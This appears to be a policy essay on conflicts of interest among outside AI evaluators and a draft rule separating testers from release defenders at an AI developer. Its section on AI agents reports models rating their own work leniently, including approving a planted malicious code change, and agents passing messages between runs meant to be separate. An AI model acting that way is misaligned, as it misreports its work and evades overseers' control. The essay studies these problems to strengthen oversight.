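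A cooling-off period would leave less to judgment. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper, proposes such periods, among other safeguards, for people who audit AI companies. Neither section 3.6.1 nor the Forum's letter includes one, and AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs.

### Job talks during an assessment

One evaluator's career plans became an issue in METR's analysis of Anthropic's pace of development, which came out on 5 November 2026. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company supplied from mid-August to late October. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is rough, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating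 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi.

Bak-Coleman claims that one of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic, and that the assessment recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Both can be true, because a person discussing a job doesn't yet have it. His source for the talks is a link to the process disclosures in METR's own assessment, so METR seems to have told its readers about the conflict. His complaint is more about a standard under which the answer is "No" than about concealment.

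Disclosure on publication day helps readers decide how much to trust the study, but by then the evaluator has already chosen which data to ask for and how to word the findings. The rules for auditors and federal officials take effect earlier, as soon as job discussions begin.

How serious the conflict was depends on when the talks began and what the evaluator did afterwards. Someone who formatted charts in October could hardly have changed the result, but someone who interviewed Anthropic's researchers and then decided how to weigh their answers could have. METR's conflict policy has staff record this kind of detail, so METR should be able to provide it.

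It is also unclear which findings would have pleased Anthropic. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. A finding that its research had doubled in speed would alarm people worried about losing control of AI, but investors may well have liked it. Dario Amodei had also called for the industry to slow down while METR was still working, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that call. An evaluator hoping for a job might therefore have exaggerated the speed or played it down. The patent examiners had a much simpler incentive, because every applicant wants the patent.

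METR's published conclusions don't look like a simple favour to Anthropic, since METR disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold in a companion review. NDTV also mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team, so several people with different opinions influenced the result. That gives some protection against one colleague's bias, although outsiders can't tell how the study would have turned out without that person.

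Outsiders are in an especially bad position to check because they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers which of them depended on hidden material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

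METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. A conflict of interest does the most damage in this situation. If the data were public and had one clear interpretation, a biased evaluator would be easy to catch. Here readers have to trust the judgment of the people who saw the data, and one of those people was reportedly discussing a job with the company.

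The closest thing to a reply is a statement Anthropic made four weeks before Bak-Coleman's post. In it, as printed by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that METR's researchers "had complete independence to form their own conclusions" and that many of their conclusions matched his own. He was describing the company's conduct and did not address any evaluator's career plans. NDTV identifies him as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a post he gave up in 2024, so he appears to have returned to it. If so, the person who vouched for the evaluators' independence is also one of the two executives who approve Anthropic's own risk reports.

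### Past employers and rival investors

Job talks are about the future. Bak-Coleman also lists evaluators with a past at the company, and his examples differ more than he allows.

One researcher left OpenAI for METR, a non-profit that later credited him with work on evaluations and infrastructure in a report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not include his recent job at OpenAI. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI manipulating people's opinions, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, which describes the model and its testing. He later co-wrote an evaluation by Transluce, another non-profit, of how models, including GPT-4o, respond to people with mental health problems.

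Under a rule based on which matters a person has worked on, the consultant's case looks more serious than the former OpenAI employee's, even though the consultant may never have been an employee. He contributed to a published account of GPT-4o and then helped assess GPT-4o, which creates a self-review threat if the two pieces of work overlapped. The overlap may have been slight, because persuasion and mental health are different subjects. The former employee may not have worked on anything he later examined. He might be too kind to old colleagues, or too hard on them, and research on regulators hired from industry suggests that any favouritism would fade with time. A line in the report about each man's past work would have been easy to add and would have let readers judge.

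Ties to a competitor can bias an evaluator against the developer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If it still holds the stake, it owns part of a company that is looking for faults in its main rival. AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose such a stake, but forbids control only by the developer under evaluation. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

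He recommends looking at medicine, where the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count ties to a company with a competing product as conflicts of interest. An expert with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations it affects. The internal auditors' standards similarly distinguish advising from signing. Under this arrangement, Goodfire's researchers could look inside OpenAI's models and report what they saw, while people without such a tie decided what it meant for safety. This would work well for clear observations but less well for subtle ones, because in a young field the researchers who made them may be the only people who can interpret them.

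### Friends, donors and free tokens

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. Gyges first cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

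Those ties may breach the ban on close personal ties in Anthropic's policy, depending on whom the ban covers. METR can comply by choosing its reviewers carefully if the ban applies only to them, but compliance is much harder if it applies to the whole organisation, including the managers who control a reviewer's career. Gyges thinks the managers' friendships are important because of that control. Audit rules support this point, since they often cover people who can influence an audit as well as those who carry it out.

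METR recently received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a charity whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had paid for the programme. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would reach METR, but admits to having no proof. If the grant was part of the $71 million that METR raised in six months, it made up about a seventh of that money, which is a lot to lose but not enough to close the organisation. Bak-Coleman makes a broader argument about funding, asking how people would feel if oil billionaires funded the charities that paid for independent evaluators of BP and Shell.

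The comparison with oil shows why the arrangement looks bad, but the donors' incentive is less clear here. Many of them gave money because they fear AI, and they may prefer an alarming report about Anthropic to a reassuring one, even if it lowers the value of their shares. That would still be a bias, and METR would benefit from having donors who disagree with one another. El Destape reports that METR's funders also include several large foundations outside this circle, such as Packard and Pew.

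Tokens are the tie that Anthropic controls most directly. Gyges points out that METR refuses cash but accepts tokens that might be worth millions of dollars. Some of this is unavoidable, because an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if she had to pay the list price, she would either run fewer tests or send large sums to the company she was testing. But METR also uses tokens for its general research and engineering. When an evaluator can use Heron for free in work other than testing Heron, that is closer to a gift, and she would miss it if the relationship ended badly.

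METR told reporters that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what the company is doing, much less check it. This is probably true of the company as a whole. METR's small staff matters less for a study of one well-chosen question, such as whether a monitoring system works, provided nobody presents the study as supervision of everything else.

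### Working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators' contracts with developers changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. METR's review of the misalignment chapter in Anthropic's August risk report still followed the old terms. Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's check before publication. But they wrote the review knowing that Anthropic could stop its publication, so the unused veto may still have had some effect.

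The new terms Anthropic announced on 15 October remove the veto for METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outsiders could publish, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff.

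Anthropic's "embedded evaluators" are not all equally free. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review, which gives SecureBio a reason to want the review to go smoothly.

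On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and does not mention the pledge. According to thezvi, some former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

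| | METR's October review of one chapter | METR's team inside Anthropic | Apollo's team inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three named contributors | Six, with office space and company hardware | Six, for four months |
| Access | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Roughly that of the company's risk assessment staff, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
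| Company's power over the text | Could veto the review or redact any part | No veto over findings on risks, incidents and practices; may require narrowly defined redactions | May request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's answer to a redaction | Told readers there were none | May question it publicly without revealing the content | May explain how it affects the conclusions |

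Apollo also accepted an unusual condition on interviews. It can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer at Heron's developer tells an embedded evaluator that somebody switched off the monitoring for two weeks in June. Under Apollo's terms, she could look for the gap in the logs and publish what she found. In that case the condition would do little harm and would protect the company from rumours. But suppose the engineer says that his manager told him to stop looking for a certain kind of failure. There is probably no log of that conversation, so the evaluator would have to ask the company to confirm it, and the request might reveal who had talked.

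In its letter, the Forum instead asks for candid one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff. METR proposed something similar the day before Anthropic's announcement, when it called on developers to allow private staff interviews, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. A private interview protects employees only if the evaluator can use what they say without identifying them, which is difficult when only three people work on the system.

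METR now works inside two competing companies, so its staff could learn how Anthropic trains its models and then work with OpenAI's engineers. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and designed its measures mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. These levels can also help keep information from passing between two teams. With about 35 employees, however, METR may not have enough specialists to keep the teams entirely separate. Strict separation would also make it harder to notice that one company's safeguards are worse than the other's, because someone who has seen both is best placed to compare them.

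### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a problem for independence. The companies can also dismiss their evaluators, and METR's staff know that Anthropic can dismiss them. Gyges contrasts this with the position of bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators. Supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't dismiss one it dislikes.

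Apollo's four months at OpenAI raise the same problem on a shorter timescale. The agreement is a pilot, so Apollo will be writing its two reports while OpenAI is presumably deciding whether to invite it back. This can put pressure on Apollo even if nobody makes a threat. Bak-Coleman lists future access among the pressures that AEF-1 cannot address. A rule about jobs would not address it either, because the evaluator may only want to keep the job she has.

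The Forum's letter proposes three partial remedies. Funders should assure evaluators that the money will continue after an unflattering report. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators, in court or otherwise, for reasonable methods and conclusions. Evaluators should also be able to talk to a company's board without going through its executives. This last right may be the most valuable. The Pentagon's director of operational testing has a similar right, and board members who have heard directly from the evaluators will at least ask questions if the executives then end the contract.

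All of this depends on promises and contracts. The letter's signatories want conditions like theirs to be "standardized, codified, and enforced", and Gyges likewise argues that companies can't opt out of oversight that the law requires. A statute could stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, or at least require them to explain publicly why they dismissed one. It would not automatically solve the problem of evaluators discussing jobs with developers, just as section 208 did not solve it for patent examiners.

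### Criticism from a dependent reviewer

The review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is the best evidence that METR doesn't always go easy on the company, despite their many ties.

Anthropic argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. The argument relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR's reviewers criticised its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. They also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, they thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before it could automate research fully.

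METR's reviewers wrote that they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. They agreed with it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, and METR prepared a milder review to match. METR kept the harsher original online and recommended that readers use it, which suggests that it wasn't trying to please Anthropic.

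METR was candid, but candour was fairly easy for both sides here. METR criticised the reasoning but accepted the conclusion, so Anthropic didn't have to withdraw or delay a model. The review came out in May, three months after the report. Nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells a developer, days before a launch, that the risk is too high.

The review also contains a self-review threat, unrelated to Anthropic's money or friendship. METR accepted the company's conclusion partly because of its own earlier tests, so if those tests had missed an ability, METR would have had to discover its own mistake. An accountant would want somebody else to check the tests, but few others had them.

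The reviewers examined the evidence that Anthropic chose to use. In the updated review, METR noted that the report relied substantially on non-public material, including the survey, internal tests of AI research and internal monitoring. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep this material out of the report. Even a frank reviewer may not examine a company's decisions about secrecy unless the terms of the review require it. By November, METR was at least reporting on the redactions to its own work.

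Individual staff have sometimes been blunter than the organisation. After the November assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote, as quoted by thezvi, that on her reading of her colleagues' report, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was giving her own opinion and had not taken part in the investigation. The formal review had only called an early crossing plausible. People who are afraid of losing access don't usually talk this way in public, but Anthropic may not have minded, which makes the episode hard to interpret.

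In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra also argues that evaluators shouldn't have to be trusted so much. She worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies don't yet make standard safety claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop standards from opaque judgments.

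If she is right, independence rules are partly a substitute for publication. A reader who can rerun the analysis of Heron's tests has little need to know who the analyst used to work for. Some subjects will still need independence rules, since nobody should publish a working method for making a pathogen. Commercial secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding material, and they accounted for at least part of what Anthropic removed in November.

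### The shortage of people without ties

Evaluators usually defend their ties to AI companies by saying that few people without such ties could do the work. The field is young, and a handful of developers employ many of the people who know how to test a powerful model. El Destape reports that METR's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A rule excluding all former employees of developers might leave independent evaluators who are easy to fool.

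A past job at a developer is also poor evidence of loyalty to it. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she said that she had been one of its most openly critical employees and that she left in 2022 partly because she expected to be more effective from outside. Someone who resigned in protest is more likely to be biased against her old employer than toward it. Bak-Coleman anticipates this objection and replies that his argument is about the structure and how the public sees it, not individual motives. That is a fair reply about trust, but it doesn't show that excluding former employees would make the findings more accurate.

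The shortage of evaluators is a much better reason to tolerate past ties to a developer than to tolerate talks about a future job there. An evaluator can't undo three years at OpenAI, and METR may have hired her for what she learned there. But she can put off talking to a recruiter until the assessment is finished, or tell her employer and hand her part of the work to a colleague. METR would then lose one person on one project. A long cooling-off period after the assessment would do more harm, since it might discourage people from becoming evaluators at all, and ratings analysts at Moody's were more accurate when they had better prospects of being hired elsewhere.

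The developer can act too. This would be easy for a company the size of Anthropic, because its recruiters need only a list of the people currently assessing its models.

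## Drafting and running a rule for an AI developer

Most conflict rules for lawyers protect a client's secrets and a lawyer's loyalty. Neither is at risk when Heron's red-team leader starts to defend the model, because one employer owns the secrets and pays for both the attack and the defence. The risk to a developer is that its tests become less reliable, and a rule borrowed from a court is worth having only if it helps prevent that.

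### Which borrowed rules still work

A quick way to test a borrowed rule is to ask whether it would still do any good if every employee could read every document about Heron. The lawyers' rule on former clients would not, and neither would the courts' test for experts who change sides. A developer also should not extend one tester's conflict to all her colleagues, as law firms often must, because then nobody in the company could defend the model.

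Rules that protect the quality of someone's earlier work, such as the bar on investigating officers becoming prosecutors, pass the test. So do the rule against arguing and testifying at the same trial and the duty to stop work on a matter during job negotiations.

Unlike many of the lawyers' rules, this one can't be waived by consent, because most of the people Heron's tests protect are outside the company and have no way to consent.

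Nobody at Heron's developer has the job of arguing against release, as an opposing lawyer would in court, so a rule that stops testers from defending a release must leave them free to object to it. A court that discovers a conflict of interest can also order a new trial. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo what people did with the model in the meantime, so somebody has to look for conflicts before the release is approved.

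### Defining the matter

The widest definition of a matter covers everything a developer releases, so someone who spent a week testing a small translation model could not take part in the argument over Heron. The narrowest definition treats each model as a separate matter, so the red-team leader could attack Heron's filter in March knowing that in June she would have to vouch for the same filter in Heron's successor.

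Grouping models by the safeguards they share avoids both problems, but some safeguards, such as company-wide monitoring, cover every model. Grouping by those would put all releases back into one matter, so the company can treat each such safeguard as a separate matter. Whoever tested the monitoring may not help write the chapter arguing that it is good enough, but may still defend a model she never tested. Dividing the work by chapter is practical for long reports, such as Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which runs to 186 pages according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

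The company should list the models in each matter before testing starts. Afterwards, a manager who wants a particular person to defend Heron has a reason to draw the boundary around her. The rule could begin:

> A matter consists of one model and every later model that relies on the same main safeguards. A safeguard that covers all the company's models is a separate matter. The head of assessment lists the models in each matter before testing begins.

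### Who may do what

| Work a person has done in the matter | What she may still do | What she may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Tested or attacked the model, or designed an automated test of it | Write up the evidence and its limits; correct facts in other people's drafts; object to the release | Write, edit or present the case for release; approve the release |
| Built or patched the safeguards | Explain them to the red team and suggest attacks; defend the release | Sign a finding that the safeguards held; approve the release |
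| Audited whether the company followed its procedure | Report to the board; give evidence about what she checked | Defend or approve the release; recommend a waiver |
| Argued for the release | Answer reviewers' objections; go on defending the model | Approve the release; assess anything in the matter until a waiting period ends |
| Approved the release | Explain the decision in public | Investigate a complaint about it |

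The rule needs a threshold for what counts as testing, or it will cover people who barely took part. It should apply to anyone who chose what to test, ran a test or interpreted the result, which is a better threshold than the count of hours that audit regulators use. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 conclusion on automated research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees supplied evidence and should remain free to defend a release. The rule should cover whoever wrote the questions or decided how to count a missing answer, because they were assessing the model.

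The hardest distinction to maintain is between correcting facts and arguing. Suppose the red team broke through eleven times and the defenders' draft mentions "a handful" of successful attacks. The red-team leader can insist on "eleven", and if the defenders refuse, the report includes her correction beside their sentence. If the draft argues that eleven break-ins are tolerable because the engineers patched them all, she has no fact to correct, although she may still object.

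Under this arrangement, testers may argue against a release but not for it, because a company can easily reward a tester for supporting a launch and seldom has a motive to reward her for opposing one. However, regulators may read her silence as approval. To limit this risk, the company should record whether each tester read the case for release, so that nobody treats silence about an unread draft as an endorsement.

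> Assessors write and sign the account of what they did and found. They may correct any factual statement in the case for release and may object to the release. They may not write, edit or present the case for release.

### How long, and what happens during job talks

It makes sense to permanently bar an assessor from defending the release of a model she tested, because her own work remains in question for as long as anyone argues about that model. The bar is a minor restriction, since most models stay on sale only briefly. For later models with the same safeguards, a fixed waiting period is enough if another team has examined those safeguards in the meantime, because she would then be defending that team's findings. A release defender who wants to become an assessor should also wait, because arguing for a position biases people toward it, and they correct for only part of that bias.

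> An assessor may never defend a model she assessed. She may defend a later model in the matter if twelve months have passed since she last worked on an assessment in it and another team has since tested the shared safeguards from start to finish. A release defender must wait twelve months after last arguing for a model before she assesses anything in the matter.

Laws on job negotiations deal with offers from outside employers. At an AI developer, a tester may be tempted by an offer from the group that writes the risk reports, so the duty to step aside has to cover internal applications too.

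The clause should also use words that people can apply to themselves. One part of Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers does this well. It defines close personal relationships as family ties, romantic ties and shared homes, and it applies the ban to everyone above the reviewer in her own organisation. The definition omits ordinary friendships, which is a real gap, but people can tell whether it covers them.

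> An assessor who applies for a job as a release defender, or discusses a job with a company that her findings could help or harm, reports it the same day. She stops work on the matter unless the talks end without a job.

### Waivers, pay and promotion

The person who grants waivers should rely on the assessment and gain nothing from an early launch. In most companies, that suggests a board committee. At Anthropic, it could also be the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to approve the choice of outside reviewers and to request an outside review of a risk report, so the Trust could also rule on reviewers' conflicts of interest. This would work only if the Trust used its powers, and thezvi points out that it had not requested a review of the August report.

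Board members also need someone to tell them whether a waiver was necessary. The head of internal audit could do this, since that person already tells boards in other industries how far to trust the chief risk officer's reports, according to *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Few AI developers seem to have such a person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and gave seven of them zero for internal audit, though some of those companies may have auditors they don't mention.

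> Only the board's safety committee may waive this rule, and at most twice a year. It must grant each waiver in writing before the work begins. The internal auditor advises on each request. The risk report lists the role each waiver covers and the reason for it.

None of this helps a tester whose boss wants the launch. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people who challenge a decision need pay and promotion that don't depend on it going ahead. They compare the protection these people need to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished.

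Shares are harder to deal with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts in the field hold equity in AI developers, and a developer's own staff usually receive it as part of their pay. Heron's developer could bar assessors from selling shares for several months after a release they tested. They would then gain less from a successful launch day, but they would still want the company to prosper.

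Testers also need a path to promotion. If the only senior jobs in safety involve writing or presenting risk reports, a good tester will want to move into one as soon as she can. A senior grade for testers, with the same pay, would weaken that incentive more than adding another clause to the rule would.

> No release defender or decision-maker may set an assessor's pay, rating or promotion. An assessor's bonus may not depend on a launch or on how many flaws she finds.

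### Thirty people and four releases

These staffing figures are invented. Heron's developer has 30 people qualified to test a model or defend one. Each release needs 8 assessors, and the company makes 4 releases a year, all with the same main safeguards. That pace is roughly realistic, since *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure of one major release about every 110 days.

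Suppose the company wants a new team to test each model and bars assessors from defending any release for twelve months. Eight people test the first model, which leaves 22 free to defend it. Eight others test the second, leaving 14, and eight more test the third, leaving 6. The fourth model needs eight people who haven't yet tested one, but only 6 remain.

Hiring two more people would complete the fourth team but leave nobody to defend the fourth release. If each case for release takes three people, the company needs at least 35. The shortage would continue in later years, because with a release every quarter, four teams are always within their twelve months. The company would run out of fresh teams sooner, at the third release, if 10 of the 30 people had built the safeguards and therefore couldn't test them.

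| Arrangement | Free to defend releases 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh team each time, twelve-month bar on all releases | 22, 14, 6, then too few assessors | The company runs out of people |
| Standing team of 8, same bar | 22, 22, 22, 22 | The team grows familiar with the safeguards and their makers |
| Bar limited to the same release, assessors may test again | 22, 22, 22, 22 | Testers may expect to defend the next model |
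| Two of the 8 assessors change each time, twelve-month bar on all releases | 22, 20, 18, 16 | New members need training; some familiarity remains |

A standing team best protects the tests from being swayed by testers' hopes of becoming advocates, because its members know they won't defend a release soon. But after a year of attacking the same filters, they may keep trying the attacks that worked last time, and they will know the engineers who wrote the filters well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that rotation also has a drawback, which is that it reduces continuity, since each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems.

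The bar limited to one release appears to need as few people as the standing team, but it gives up most of the protection. A tester who may defend the next model in three months has nearly as much reason to test the shared filter leniently as one who must defend this model. The limited bar also works only if the company drops its demand for fresh teams. Otherwise the fourth team would still be two people short, no matter how brief the bar was.

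Changing two assessors each time is probably the best choice for a company of this size. At least 16 people remain free to defend every release, and each team includes two people who haven't grown used to the safeguards. A company with only 12 qualified people would need a narrower bar or outside help, because this schedule requires 14 assessors by the end of the year.

### How the rule fails, and what reveals it

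A rule like this can fail while everyone appears to obey it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest turning a company's policy into specific controls and checking whether each one is in place. For Heron, one control might be that nobody on the list of assessors appears in the edit history of the case for release. A reviewer can check that in an afternoon, but she needs other records to find subtler failures.

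The most likely evasion is a ghost-written defence, in which the red-team leader drafts the safeguards chapter in a private file and a colleague pastes it into the report under his own name. The edit history then shows several finished pages arriving at once. Many people innocently write elsewhere and paste, so the reviewer should also compare the text with the testers' notes and messages. She can also ask the named author to explain the chapter without help. If he can't explain why the description of a danger changed from "unlikely" in an earlier draft to "somewhat unlikely", somebody else probably made the judgment.

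Waivers become routine when everybody knows the committee will approve them. The reviewer should count requests and refusals, and check the dates. A waiver dated after the work began is itself a breach. Two approvals and no refusals in a year are weak evidence that waivers have become routine, but if both waivers name the same person, that suggests the company depends on that person and should train another.

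Softened findings are harder to catch because much of the softening may happen before anyone writes a draft. The reviewer can pick ten successful attacks from the test logs and look for each one in the final report. If three are missing, she asks who left them out. To catch later changes, she compares the first signed findings with the published version and notes who asked for each milder word. Anthropic's trial sabotage report shows that such comparisons are possible. Its main draft was finished on 20 August 2025, and Anthropic edited it in response to reviewers before completing it on 26 October. Some changes will be corrections, so the reviewer should check whether the changes consistently make the findings milder.

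Finally, the attackers may be independent but have no influence. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend recording who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still reverse it and what happened afterwards. A challenge recorded after the decision is a warning sign, because the company heard the objection too late for it to matter. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of releases stopped. At Heron, a year of serious findings that led to no delay, no new safeguard and no changed wording would be a bad sign. But the company shouldn't set a target for changes, because managers could meet it by proposing something reckless and then withdrawing it.

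All of these checks assume that the records exist. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons help had not run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the same setting switched off both the filters and the logging. A reviewer who sampled only the logged traffic would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers should start with an independent measure of activity, such as the computer time the red team used, and check whether the logs account for all of it.

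Interviews can fill some gaps. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of a reviewer, but they also cite research in which staff told reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. A reviewer who asks every assessor "Did anyone ask you to change a finding?" will get more honest answers if the company doesn't see who said what.

Most of this is inexpensive. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheaper and less disruptive than model audits, with results that stay valid for longer. The company could compare the lists of names before every release and hire an outsider for the full review once a year. If someone appears on more than one list without a waiver, the launch should wait until someone else has redone that person's part.

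### AI agents that test and write

Heron's developer could have the same AI agent attack the model and then draft the risk report. The agent has no career to protect, but it may still rate its own work too favorably.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the work appeared in a new conversation, as something a user had supplied. At other times the model rated it in a follow-up to its own previous answer, or within the same answer. The models were often more lenient in the follow-up, especially when they had actually produced the work. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve a code change that carried out a planted malicious instruction.

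The bias also made the ratings less useful for telling good work from bad. Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that a working piece of code gets a higher rating than a broken one. It was 0.99 when models rated code in a new conversation and 0.89 when they rated it in the same answer in which they wrote it. The models were more lenient toward their broken code than toward their working code.

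The bias depended mostly on whether the work appeared in the model's own part of the conversation, so the simplest remedy is to start a new session for the review, which takes almost no effort. Telling a model that it had written the work did not produce the bias by itself, and giving the model more room to reason did not reliably remove it. A developer should also test its AI reviewers on work they have just produced, because they look more reliable on stock examples. The models in this experiment are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

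A new session of the same model is still a poor substitute for an independent reviewer. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarises research in which AI judges favoured output from their own or related models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) used four AI judges and, in its final check, removed whichever judge was scoring its own behaviour. This changed only 6 of 318 verdicts, but all 6 went from safe to misaligned. The other judges limited the lenient judge's influence, so the effect could be larger when a single model does the whole review.

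Claude's review of the August 2026 risk report was still useful to readers as criticism. Anthropic gave a Mythos 5 model access to internal messages and documents and asked whether the draft left anything out. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes and began with a disclosure that the model was reviewing an assessment of models like itself. It then criticised one section for being more reassuring than the evidence allowed, and Anthropic for removing an informative incident entirely. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but did not expand the relevant sections before publication. With another week, the review might have had more influence on the report.

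The red-team leader could also get round the rule by asking an agent to "write the case for releasing Heron", the chapter she isn't allowed to write herself. The rule should treat that chapter as hers, since she chose the instructions and the evidence. It should also require testing agents and drafting agents to run on separate systems, because telling them not to communicate may not be enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in the OpenAI incident of mid-2026, agents exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to be separate, and built a new message board within days of losing the old one.

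> An AI agent's work counts as the work of whoever instructed it. An agent session that ran a test may describe the result, but a different session must judge it. A named person who did not assess the model signs the case for release.

### Objections to the rule

Managers will probably object first that experts are scarce. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the same argument against excluding everyone with past ties to a developer. But the draft rule restricts only which task a person does next, not whom the company may hire, and the staffing example suggests that a company with 30 qualified people can follow it if it doesn't require a new team each time.

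A stronger objection is that the company loses the tester's overall verdict when it is favourable. If she believes after three weeks of attacks that Heron is safer than the defenders claim, she may correct their facts but can't tell the regulator that the company should go ahead. Testers can still pass on facts, and the defenders can ask them as many questions as they like, so an overlooked problem with file permissions could still reach the report. Some regulators would miss the tester's opinion, and they would get better evidence in exchange only if the rule changes how she writes her findings, which nobody has measured in an AI developer.

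Separation could also reduce the process to a formality. Testers who never defend anything may come to see themselves as the opposition and exaggerate small flaws, while the defenders learn to wait politely until they have finished. The draft rule reduces this risk by calling for accurate findings instead of hostile ones. A tester who writes "we found no way through in three weeks" has done her job. Managers should judge her partly by what others find after the release, including serious flaws she missed and false alarms she raised.

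The rule can also slow repairs. The person who breaks a safeguard often has the best idea of how to repair it, so the draft rule lets her suggest the repair or even write it, but someone else must sign the finding that it works. The retest by a second person may add a day for a simple filter and longer for a complicated one. When criminals are already using the flaw, the engineers should install the repair at once and leave the independent retest until afterwards.

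### Lighter options

A company that finds all this too burdensome could begin with signed dissents. Every assessor gets the final case for release and has two days to attach an objection, which goes to the board before the decision. This adds almost no work and still uses everything the testers know. But someone who hopes to defend the next model may not want to sign. Rosenbacke and colleagues would keep challengers' names out of the public record so that junior staff can object without suffering for it later, though the board would still know the names.

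A separate challenge team costs more but relies less on individual courage. Its job is to criticise the case for release, which its members didn't write. The two internal reviewers of the trial report by Bowman and colleagues had this role. A challenge team is good at finding weak arguments. Unless it can run its own tests, it is less likely to notice that a tester never tried an attack because she expected to defend the result.

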